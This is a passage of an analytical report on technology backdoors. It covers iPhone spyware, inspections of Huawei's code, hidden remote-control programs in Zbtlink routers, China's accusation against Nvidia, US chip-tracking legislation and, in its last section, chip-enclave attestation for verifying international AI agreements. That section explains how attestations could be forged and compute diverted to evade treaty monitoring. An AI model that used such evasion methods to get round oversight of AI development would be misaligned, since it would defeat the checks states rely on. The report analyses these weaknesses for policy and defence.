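Russia's security service, the FSB, had blamed the United States in June, about six months before Larin's team described the registers. It alleged that malware on thousands of iPhones exploited software vulnerabilities "provided by the manufacturer", in the translation by *Russia accuses Apple of helping US spy on iPhone users*, and that this showed close cooperation between Apple and the NSA. Apple said it had "never worked with any government to insert a backdoor into any Apple product", and the NSA declined to comment. Axios' *Russia accuses U.S. of hacking thousands of iPhones* (2023) notes that the FSB published no technical details of the malware. The FSB also gave no evidence that Apple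 had cooperated or known of the spying, according to *Russia says US hacked thousands of iPhones in spy plot; Apple denies*.

Apple's complicity is only alleged, although the hidden function has been demonstrated. Kaspersky's findings support the FSB's claim that somebody was spying on iPhones in Russia, but The Record reports that Kaspersky has not attributed the campaign to any government. The registers are not good evidence against Apple either, because a forgotten debugging tool and a deliberate backdoor could look the same in the chip.

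The method for exploiting the registers later spread to other attackers. In March 2026 Google and the security company iVerify described Coruna, a set of iPhone hacking tools used first by a customer of an unnamed surveillance company, then by attackers in Ukraine and criminals in China. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) identifies one of the tools as an updated version of the Triangulation code that exploited the registers, and Kaspersky is confident that the same author wrote both. The code may have been sold, leaked or stolen, so the identity of its later users does not establish who commissioned it. By then it worked only on iPhones without Apple's updates.

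## Inspection of Huawei and the findings in Chinese-made routers, 2010–2026

A government that distrusts a foreign supplier can ask to read its source code, where an undisclosed function is easier to spot than in photographs of a chip. Britain did this with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, which won a contract for a major upgrade of BT's network in 2004 and later supplied most of the other large British operators. In 2010 the company and the government agreed that specialists would examine Huawei's products at a new centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC).

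### Inspectors on Huawei's payroll

Huawei owned and ran the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) and paid all its costs, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*. GCHQ sponsored the security clearances of the staff, who needed the same level of clearance as members of the intelligence services. Andy Hopkins, who ran the centre at the time, had spent 40 years at GCHQ. The staff worked for Huawei, but their first duty was to give GCHQ the assurance it required.

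In 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned whether a centre staffed by Huawei could be independent enough. It recommended that GCHQ employ the staff or, at least, that the government supervise them more closely. The UK Government kept them as Huawei employees, mainly so that they would have full access to the company's equipment, code and design teams. In early 2014 it created an oversight board chaired by Ciaran Martin, a senior GCHQ official, with a Huawei executive as his deputy. Most members came from the government, but two came from BT and Vodafone and three from Huawei. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters each year and found no major concerns in the first audit.

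The Swiss inquiry into Crypto AG thought that only domestic suppliers would let a government examine their equipment closely. Britain had unusually deep access to the products of a foreign supplier, Huawei, but that access depended on the company's cooperation. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* disclosed that a contractual matter had in practice limited the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in choosing which products the inspectors analysed. The board insisted that nothing should constrain that choice.

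### Several hundred flaws

In its first report, in 2015, the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the arrangements had sufficiently reduced any risk to national security. In its *Annual Report 2019*, it could offer only "limited assurance". The centre, with 38 staff, had completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators.

Many of these flaws were basic. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies. A later release had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

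The inspectors also counted how often the base station's software used unsafe functions to copy data in memory. A safe function checks that the data will fit in the space set aside for it. Without that check, an attacker may be able to send too much data and overwrite whatever is stored next to it. On a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted networks, the software called safe functions over 5,000 times and unsafe ones over 600 times, so the unsafe share was about

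600 ÷ (5,000 + 600) ≈ 11 per cent.

Some source code redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran an unsafe one. Anyone reading the code would see the safe name and assume the safety check took place. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them, but it warned that a range of attackers could exploit them. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed that the report confirmed that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The board had not written that, and the NCSC's judgement covered only the defects that the inspectors had found.

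Cleared staff had been reading Huawei's code for eight years, working with an intelligence agency that had strong reason to look for a backdoor. A crude backdoor in the inspected code is therefore unlikely. The inspection is weaker evidence about the software running in the networks, because the inspectors could not show that it came from the code they had read.

### Reproducible builds

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a device runs. A vendor could give inspectors clean source code and ship a binary made from something else. To rule this out, the inspectors need a reproducible build, in which the same source code and tools always produce the same binary. They can then take four steps:

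1. They inspect the source code.
2. They compile it on their own machines.
3. They compute a digital fingerprint of the resulting binary.
4. They compare it with the fingerprint of the binary installed in the network.

If the fingerprints match, the inspected code produces the installed binary. A mismatch proves nothing if the build is not reproducible. For example, a program that records its compilation time will have a different fingerprint with each build, even if nobody has tampered with it. Inspectors can also analyse the binary directly, as they did when counting Huawei's memory functions, but this is much slower than reading source code.

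The board set a looser target for Huawei, "binary equivalence", which allowed harmless differences between the two files. Four products were to serve as a trial. By 2018 the centre could repeatedly build one, a piece of broadband equipment, from source, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. No British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks could not provide. At the end of 2018 the centre had not finished checking the other three products.

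The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed Huawei's build process. The machines that compiled the software contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the outdated tools could produce different results from the same source. Components with the same version number could differ significantly. HCSEC and the NCSC thought redesigning the process from scratch would be better than continuing the trial. By 2021 the Oversight Board had reported progress on binary equivalence, but it saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software during 2020.

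Reading source code can reveal a vendor's honest mistakes even if inspectors can't be sure the code matches the binary. But a vendor that wants to hide a backdoor can leave it out of the copy it gives the inspectors, and without a reproducible build they cannot detect the omission.

A backdoor can remain even when an independent build matches the shipped binary exactly. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the intruders inserted their code while the company's servers were compiling the software, so an independent build from the original source would have exposed a difference. At Juniper, however, the intruders changed a constant in the source code. A reproducible build would have included the change, and only someone who read the code carefully could have noticed it. If the compiler inserts a backdoor, both builds will contain it, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. A matching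 binary also does not rule out a backdoor in the chip that runs it.

In July 2020 the British government told operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It said it was doing so because new American export controls would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, which would make its products harder to assess. It did not claim to have found a backdoor.

### The NSA in Huawei's network

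Some of the best evidence of a state tampering with Huawei equipment concerns the United States. The NSA's leaked catalogue lists HALLUXWATER, an implant for Huawei firewalls. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had also broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, in an operation it called Shotgiant. The agency wanted to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military and to learn how to exploit Huawei's products, which many NSA targets used. According to Der Spiegel, the agency copied source code and internal email.

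The published documents do not show whether the Chinese military controlled Huawei, and they do not clear the company, since the agency may have kept its findings secret. William Plummer, a Huawei spokesman, said that if the reports were true, the Americans were doing to Huawei what they had always accused China of doing through it.

In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that the United States could not trust Huawei to be free of foreign state influence. In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission moved to stop federally funded operators from buying equipment from companies such as Huawei and ZTE because it feared that their close ties to the Chinese government would allow backdoors, according to ITPro's *UK gov*.

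The most specific charge came in February 2020, when American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through interfaces built for police wiretaps. Huawei replied that only the network operators' authorized staff could use those interfaces, and that it had never endangered its customers' networks. The officials published no technical evidence, so this remains an allegation.

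### Hidden access in Zbtlink routers

In August 2026 the American security company VulnCheck published technical evidence of a kind missing from the Huawei dispute. It concerned Zbtlink, a brand of the much smaller Shenzhen manufacturer Zhibotong Electronics (ZBT). In *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up*, Baines describes a hidden program in the firmware of a Zbtlink router that he bought. The program runs under the name "kworker", which normally belongs to harmless parts of the Linux kernel. It contacts a remote server and, without trying to verify the server's identity, runs any command it receives with full control of the router. Since the router starts the connection, an ordinary firewall will usually let it through.

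To test this, Baines's team impersonated the server on an isolated network and took control of the router within seconds. They also found the program, which they named ENDLESSDOORS, in 21 firmware files on Zbtlink's download page. DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026) reports more than 20 affected models, but Baines lists exactly 20. He did not warn the manufacturer before publishing because he did not see the program as a mistake to be fixed.

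VulnCheck then bought an $88 router from a New York company, Deep Orange, and traced it to ZBT. The router's 2019 firmware was too old to contain ENDLESSDOORS, but in *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain*, Baines reports finding two other hidden programs in it. The numbers in the table come from his two posts, except for the estimate of 100,000 routers, which WaterISAC's *Backdoor Identified in Chinese-Made Zbtlink Router Firmware* (2026) attributes to VulnCheck's researchers.

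| Program | How an operator reaches it | Check before it runs a command | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENDLESSDOORS | The router calls a server | None | 20 models, an estimated 100,000 routers or more |
| DARKLANTERN | The router accepts messages from the internet | A checksum with the same key in every copy, and a hardware address that can be all zeros | 203 routers seen in 22 countries |
| SPEAKINGSTONE | The router calls a server | None | 392 routers seen calling a backup address |

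SPEAKINGSTONE can do the most. It can send out the customer's password for the internet connection, redirect requests for websites to other servers, and open a tunnel for remote logins. Its backup address was a domain name that nobody owned any more, so VulnCheck registered it, and 392 routers had contacted it by 21 August.

None of the three programs is a "nobody but us" backdoor. Anyone who can intercept a router's calls can take over ENDLESSDOORS or SPEAKINGSTONE, and anyone who has studied DARKLANTERN can send it commands over the internet.

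ZBT told customers that ENDLESSDOORS was a technical support tool, used only at the customer's request, and that nobody had ever used it for unauthorized access. It suspended sales of the affected routers, according to *Code Hidden In 'White-Labeled' Routers Gives Chinese Servers Full Control* (Garland, 2026). Baines found no way for a customer to make such a request, and pointed out that ZBT could not know who had used a function that was open to others. It is also hard to explain why a support tool would have a disguised name. ZBT's reply confirms that the function was its own, so ENDLESSDOORS counts as a documented manufacturer's backdoor, while the other two count as demonstrated.

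There is much less evidence that a state ordered any of this. Of the 392 routers that called the backup address, 390 were in China, and 83 per cent of the 392 were on the network of state-owned China Mobile. Baines concludes that SPEAKINGSTONE is "domestic Chinese surveillance technology". *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide*, from Tom's Hardware, repeats this conclusion more cautiously.

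However, only routers with no main server configured call the backup address, so these 392 are not a representative sample. Of them, 363 were the same model with the same firmware, which suggests a batch that China Mobile supplied to its customers. Operators often manage such routers remotely and may have legitimate reasons to read connection settings. But that does not explain why the programmers split the backup address into fragments, apparently to hide it from text searches. The concealment suggests that somebody wanted secret control, but it could have been the manufacturer, the operator or the state. Baines published no government order and no record that anyone's data was collected. DW found no public evidence that anyone had used ENDLESSDOORS against customers.

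### The lawsuits against TP-Link

Texas sued TP-Link, a much larger router brand, early in 2026, and Florida, Iowa, Montana and Nebraska followed. Their cases do not depend on a backdoor. According to Cybernews' *US states sue TP-Link*, the latter four states accuse the company, which began in China and is now headquartered in California, of misleading customers about its remaining ties to China. They allege that only 0.5 per cent of the components used in its Vietnamese factory come from Vietnam, and that nearly everything else comes from or through China.

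The states also cite attacks in which Chinese and Russian state hackers exploited TP-Link routers. These attacks show that the routers had weaknesses, but they don't show that TP-Link planted them. Russian military intelligence would be unlikely to benefit from a Chinese backdoor, and ordinary criminals look for the same kinds of flaws. Unit 42's *A Deep Dive Into Attempted Exploitation of CVE-2023-33538* describes automated attempts to infect several discontinued TP-Link models with malware that would add them to a network of hijacked devices. TP-Link calls the lawsuits baseless and says that no government has access to its products.

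### Legal power over a vendor

Critics of Chinese suppliers often cite Chinese law when nobody has found a backdoor. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and assist the state's intelligence work. Huawei maintains that the law does not oblige it to plant backdoors, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that he would refuse a request to do so.

The legal argument addresses a real gap in inspection. A clean result applies only to the version the inspectors examined, and the vendor may send an update the next day. An operator that buys equipment for ten years therefore has to consider what the vendor's government could demand during that time. But the law shows only that a government could make such a demand. It is no evidence that a backdoor already exists, and it matters less if the operator can test every update before installing it.

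Other governments have comparable powers. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 allows ministers, with a judge's approval, to order communications companies to keep the ability to remove encryption they have applied. Companies may not disclose such an order without permission. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain in February 2025, after press reports that it had received an order. In 2008 the US Congress gave the government power to compel American communications providers to help it monitor foreigners abroad.

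Defenders of these laws can cite independent courts and a free press, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese company resisting its government publicly as Apple did. But those safeguards protect foreign buyers less, because the American law was written specifically for surveillance of foreigners. A Chinese or Brazilian operator could reasonably make the same argument about Cisco that an American operator makes about Huawei.

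A state's legal power over a supplier is also a poor guide to where backdoors have appeared. Export rules helped produce the weak TEA1 cipher, but the NSA altered routers in transit without needing the manufacturer's help, and the intruders at Juniper had no legal authority over the company. The CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that a government judging suppliers only by their home countries' laws would have had good reason to choose.

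## China's accusation against Nvidia and the American chip-tracking bill, 2025–2026

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet and data security, summoned the chipmaker Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip the company sold in China. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the CAC said that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. The CAC asked for supporting documents under Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Nvidia had much to lose, because the US government had promised that month to lift a licensing rule that the company expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion.

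The lawmakers' calls were real. In May, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, but it was not yet law and did not apply to any H20. The CAC gave less support for its claim about existing technology. Its statement named no experts and described no test of an H20, no message that one had sent and no command that could switch one off. This report therefore classes the backdoor as alleged. To demonstrate one, the regulator would need to publish a test that others could repeat, as VulnCheck did for the Zbtlink routers.

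American researchers did say publicly that Nvidia's chips could help with tracking. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Transformer for its article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that modern graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors used for AI, can "cryptographically attest to their identity". This published security feature does not reveal a chip's location unless someone builds a location check around it, and it does not let anyone shut the chip down. Tracking the H20 would have been of limited use to Washington anyway, because Nvidia was selling the chip in China legally.

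### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia replied the following week with a blog post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denied that Nvidia's chips contained any of the three. It also addressed Americans who wanted Congress to require kill switches, built-in controls that can disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge or consent.

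Nvidia mainly argued that anyone who gained control of such a switch could use it. Its GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as AI data centres, and their owners could not remove a control built into the hardware. Nvidia contrasted this with the optional, user-controlled functions for finding or erasing a lost phone. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

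This is a good argument against a shutdown command, but a weaker one against a location check, which gives whoever requests it no control over the chip. The Clipper comparison is also less apt than Nvidia suggested. Matt Blaze's attack let users evade the wiretap but did not let intruders in, so it better supports the prediction that smugglers would look for ways around a tracker.

Outsiders can't easily verify Nvidia's denial. The company would probably lose its Chinese customers if anyone found a backdoor, but as with Intel's random number generator, the chance of discovery may be too small for that risk to be strong evidence that there isn't one.

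### Locating a chip by signal delay

The method that Grunewald described uses "landmark" servers at known locations. A server sends the chip a question, such as a new random number, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. The signature proves which chip answered, and because the number is new, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server measures how long the exchange takes. Since the signal has to travel both ways,

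distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light in an optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

from the server. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and the equipment needs time to process the message. Such delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A smuggler therefore cannot make a distant chip look close by slowing its replies. A radio or laser link could carry the signal at nearly the full speed of light, so a cautious inspector would allow for 1,500 km.

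How much a fast reply proves depends on where the server is. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would rule out the mainland even if the signal travelled at the speed of light. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would prove little, because Guangzhou is about 800 km away. With several servers, the inspector can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

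A smuggler could place a computer in Malaysia to forward the question to a chip in China, but the extra journey would add to the delay. If the smuggler could extract the chip's secret key, the computer in Malaysia could sign the reply itself, and the chip would appear never to have moved. The method therefore relies on the chip's root of trust to keep the key secret. A smuggler could also keep the chip off the network. The inspector would get no reply and would not know whether the chip was in China, broken or still in a warehouse.

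### What Fleet Intelligence can report

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers track how their chips are performing in different data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country chips were in. The company would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. The software was optional, and a smuggler had no reason to install it.

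On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some overseas cloud providers that specialize in AI computing. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software will verify which chips these providers have and where the chips are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or penalize customers who break it.

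The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. By comparison, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone by May 2026, although none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new rule weakens the distinction Nvidia drew in 2025 between optional software and imposed controls. The affected customers know about the software, so it is not a backdoor, but they can no longer refuse it if they want to keep buying.

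### The Chip Security Act

The bill's supporters wanted a better way to catch smugglers, who often import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them on to China. In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, while denying that the company had knowingly diverted any, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

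As introduced, the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to Legis1. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026.

The committee's version allowed other methods. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, signed legal declarations by companies and location trackers as possible methods. The office expects the Commerce Department's export-control bureau to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average cost of $240,000 each a year. With so few extra staff, the bureau would have to leave much of the checking to the exporters.

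Signed declarations require trust in the company that signs them, and inspections require access to the site. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had put Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for suspected smuggling, on a no-sale list after Nvidia's inspectors could not check some shipments. Megaspeed says it complies with export rules, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof against it. A signed reply from the chip is harder to evade. It was also the cheapest option, according to a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as reported in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

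In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had been far more confident in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

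Foster wanted the bill to pass, and only the people in those meetings can confirm his account, but other evidence makes it plausible. Transformer reports that researchers had already demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100 chips, so "untested" was too strong a word for the basic method. Three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia was advertising software that could verify a chip's location. But neither shows that the method would withstand smugglers trying to defeat it on hundreds of thousands of chips. If the association was referring to reliability at that scale, its objection still has some merit.

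### Into the defence bill

The sponsors tried to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga (2026), the bill's Republican sponsor in the House, filed a version as an amendment in June. The amendment would first require an assessment of which mechanisms could reliably verify that someone had illegally diverted or accessed a chip. On 15 July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills aimed at China's access to AI chips and the equipment for making them.

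The House passed its own defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate had still not agreed to begin debate, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the final package. His was the last approval they needed, people familiar with the negotiations told the journalist Maggie Eastland. She reported that the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. That wording is looser than the original proposal, because a company might comply by keeping verified records of its stock, without adding a function to the chip. When Eastland wrote, the negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had held its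 final vote.

President Trump's administration has supported the idea of location checks more clearly than it has supported the bill. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to "explore" using location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. In November 2026 officials were working with Congress on the other two chip bills but had not endorsed any of the three, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Eastland quotes one supporter in Congress, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wanted every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

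The Chinese government has repeatedly denounced all three bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons. It therefore objects to the tracking Congress has openly proposed as well as to the secret functions the CAC suspected in the H20.

### A public rule and a private suspicion

A backdoor has to be undisclosed, so a location check required by a published law is not a backdoor, even if the buyer dislikes it. The CAC treated calls for such a law as a sign that Nvidia had already built something secret. The calls more naturally suggest that it had not, since lawmakers who knew of a working hidden tracker would have had less need to demand a public one.

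The law would still give a foreign buyer a reason to distrust the chips. The bill's original text, *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by Huizenga's office, defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to cover software, firmware and hardware. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards against misuse and theft. A buyer cannot know at the time of purchase what a later rule might require Nvidia to add through a firmware update. A disclosed function could also hide an undisclosed one, because the owner of a chip that has to respond to messages from abroad may find it hard to establish that it does not also accept other commands.

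American officials make the same argument against Huawei, and it is no better evidence that a backdoor already exists. Buyers can also reduce the risk, for example by keeping the H20 servers in a data centre off the internet, which would block a remote shutdown command.

Isolation would not help against the stricter bill that Foster plans to introduce in 2027. The Chip Security Act would only let the authorities find a diverted chip, but his new bill would require an advanced GPU to verify a licence before it could connect. If the licences had to be renewed regularly, Washington could shut down chips abroad by withholding renewal. This would not be a backdoor either, because the rule would be public, but it would give the United States the remote shutdown capability that the CAC accused Nvidia of building into the H20.

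## What would recur if chip enclaves verified AI agreements between states

The Chip Security Act is meant to let the US government know where exported chips are. If rival states agreed to limit their AI development, each would also need to know what the other's chips were doing. Several research groups have proposed that the chips report this through enclaves, which are protected areas inside their processors. In these proposals, the "prover" is the state that has to show it is complying, and the "verifier" is the state or international body that checks.

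Suppose two states agree that a large AI model must pass a safety test before its release. The prover does not want to hand over the model, because the verifier could copy it. The verifier does not want to reveal the test questions, because the prover could train the model to pass. Both could instead encrypt their data and send it to an enclave running a program that both have read. The enclave would run the test, output only "pass" or "fail", and sign a statement identifying the program that produced the result. A chip could also keep records of its everyday work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes certificates in which the prover's chips would confirm that a model came from particular code and training data.

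Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a check in which each side kept its data hidden from the other. Those three were cooperating, but a treaty would have to work between states with strong reasons to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates enclave attestation on AI chips as needing more research and development before governments could rely on it.

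### From the key in the chip to the verifier

The signed statement, or attestation, is the last step in a process that begins at the factory. At each step, the verifier has to trust a claim by the vendor.

| Link | What happens | What only the vendor can vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Key | The vendor burns a secret key into the chip | Nobody kept a copy |
| Secure boot | Code in read-only memory checks the vendor's signature on the firmware before running it | The signed firmware has no hidden functions |
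| Measurement | The chip computes a fingerprint of everything it loads | The circuit reports the fingerprint honestly, and the expected value is right |
| Enclave | The chip isolates or encrypts the memory that the program uses | There is no other way in |
| Signature | The chip signs the fingerprint and a random number from the verifier | Outsiders cannot predict the chip's own random numbers |
| Certificate | The vendor states that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip | It has certified no key that exists outside a chip |

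The measurement builds up as the machine starts. If H is a hash function, each new piece of software changes the running value:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next piece).

Altering one piece, or loading the pieces in a different order, therefore changes the final value. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out three checks that the verifier makes when the report arrives. The certificates must lead back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match the expected one, and the random number must be the one the verifier just sent, so the prover cannot replay an old report.

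A forged report can pass all three checks. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new key, could produce a valid report about any program without having the chip. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) concedes that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", because the verifier now has to trust the vendor.

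### False claims and leaked secrets

The vendor's position makes two kinds of betrayal possible. The prover could train a forbidden model while its chips certify that it has not, or the verifier could use the system to steal the prover's secrets. These may require different backdoors. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a spy agency and a manufacturer could together produce valid attestations for a fake enclave, but this would not necessarily let them decrypt the contents of an enclave that is already running. To do that, they would need to bypass its memory protection.

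A forged attestation can still leak data that the victim has not yet sent. A state relies on the enclave's attestation to decide whether it is safe to send its model there for testing. If the attestation is forged, the state sends the model encrypted in a form the spy can decrypt.

The threat a state should worry about depends on who made the chips. Beijing would worry about leaks to Washington if Chinese data centres used Nvidia chips, while Washington would worry about false reports if they used Huawei chips. A state that uses its own companies' chips protects its secrets better but makes its claims harder to believe. Gloria Z thinks states would probably not accept a system that relied only on vendors from one country.

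The prover may not need a forged report at all. An attestation describes one enclave, and the same machine could run a second program beside it. Gloria Z gives a rough example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the owner diverts 1 per cent of that capacity, reaching the 10²⁴ operations that a treaty proposal uses as its strict threshold takes

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days.

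The prover could also delete the certificate for a forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that each chip keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued, which the verifier could compare with the number it received.

### The cases compared

Each of the earlier cases has a counterpart in the signing chain or in the equipment around it.

| Case | Evidence | Who could use the access | Counterpart in a verification chip |
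|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Documented | Its owners, and other services that found the weakness | The vendor's firmware and certificates |
| ANOM | Documented | The FBI and its partners | The vendor's firmware |
| TEA1 | Documented | Anyone who learned how the cipher worked | Secret parts of the design |
| Dual EC | Weakness demonstrated, intent unproven | Anyone who held the secret number | The key burned into the chip |
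| Intel's RDRAND | No backdoor found | Unknown, if there is one | The chip's random number generator |
| NSA interdiction | Documented | The NSA | Single chips on their way to a data centre |
| Juniper's VPN | Demonstrated | Whoever chose the new constant | Firmware updates |
| Supermicro | Alleged | Supposedly the Chinese military | The circuit board around the chip |
| Nvidia's H20 | Alleged | Supposedly the US government | Location and shutdown functions |
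| Clipper | Announced, so not a backdoor | Authorities with the escrowed keys | The verification function itself |

In the documented cases, governments relied on a cooperative seller, a secret design or access to the hardware during shipping, but the other methods could do as much damage to an agreement.

### A vendor that serves its government

Crypto AG's owners controlled both the design of the machines and the repairs, so customers who found a weakness got a replacement from the same source. A chip vendor would have the same advantage, since it signs the firmware and would also sign any correction. It could even help its government without altering a product, by certifying one extra key that exists only on a government computer, and an inspector who took the chips apart would find no sign of it.

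The comparison with Crypto AG does not hold for concealment. Crypto AG's customers thought they were buying from an independent Swiss company, but everyone knows where Nvidia and Huawei are based. Two rival states would assume from the start that a vendor might help its own government. They could refuse to sign an agreement unless the vendor disclosed its designs, a demand few of Crypto AG's customers could have made.

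As one remedy, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests revoking the vendor's signing key and giving the verifier the authority to approve start-up software. The two states would also need an expected measurement that did not come from the vendor. They could get one by jointly simulating the start-up of a compliant chip and recording the result.

With this, states would no longer have to trust the vendor about the firmware, but they would still have to trust it about the circuit and the key. The first code to run measures everything that follows, so if that code is malicious, it can report whatever value the verifier expects. The paper therefore suggests opening sample chips and reading the memory that holds this code. Letting the verifier alone approve software would also create a new risk, because it could approve software that leaks the prover's secrets. A chip that required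 both states' signatures would avoid this.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving verification from the AI chip to a small, separate "guarantee processor" with an open design that anyone can audit. The processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, and everything going to or from the chip would pass through the processor. States would then have to trust the guarantee processor and its enclosure, but would not have to rely on the far more complicated AI chip to report accurately.

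If the states could not agree on who should make the guarantee processor, each could make one. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes a device in which all data passes through two processors built to the same specification by rival blocs. If their outputs differed, the device would lock, so a backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had it too. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They hope the extra cost would be tolerable, for example if the device's cost rose from 5 to 10 per cent of the price of the AI chip.

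The processors would also have to use the same random numbers, because even uncompromised devices would produce different outputs if each generated its own. Someone would have to supply those numbers, and the states would have to trust the supplier, which was the problem with Dual EC.

### A secret that outsiders cannot test for

Examining Dual EC's published points could not show whether the NSA knew the number linking them. Chip enclaves would have the same problem, because every chip needs a key and inspecting the chip cannot show whether the vendor kept a copy.

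A weak random number generator would have the same effect as a copied key. If a sabotaged generator left only 32 bits of entropy, as in the trojan that Becker and colleagues designed, someone who knew its fixed values could calculate all 2³² possible keys and check each against the chip's public key. The chip's signatures would still look valid to everyone else.

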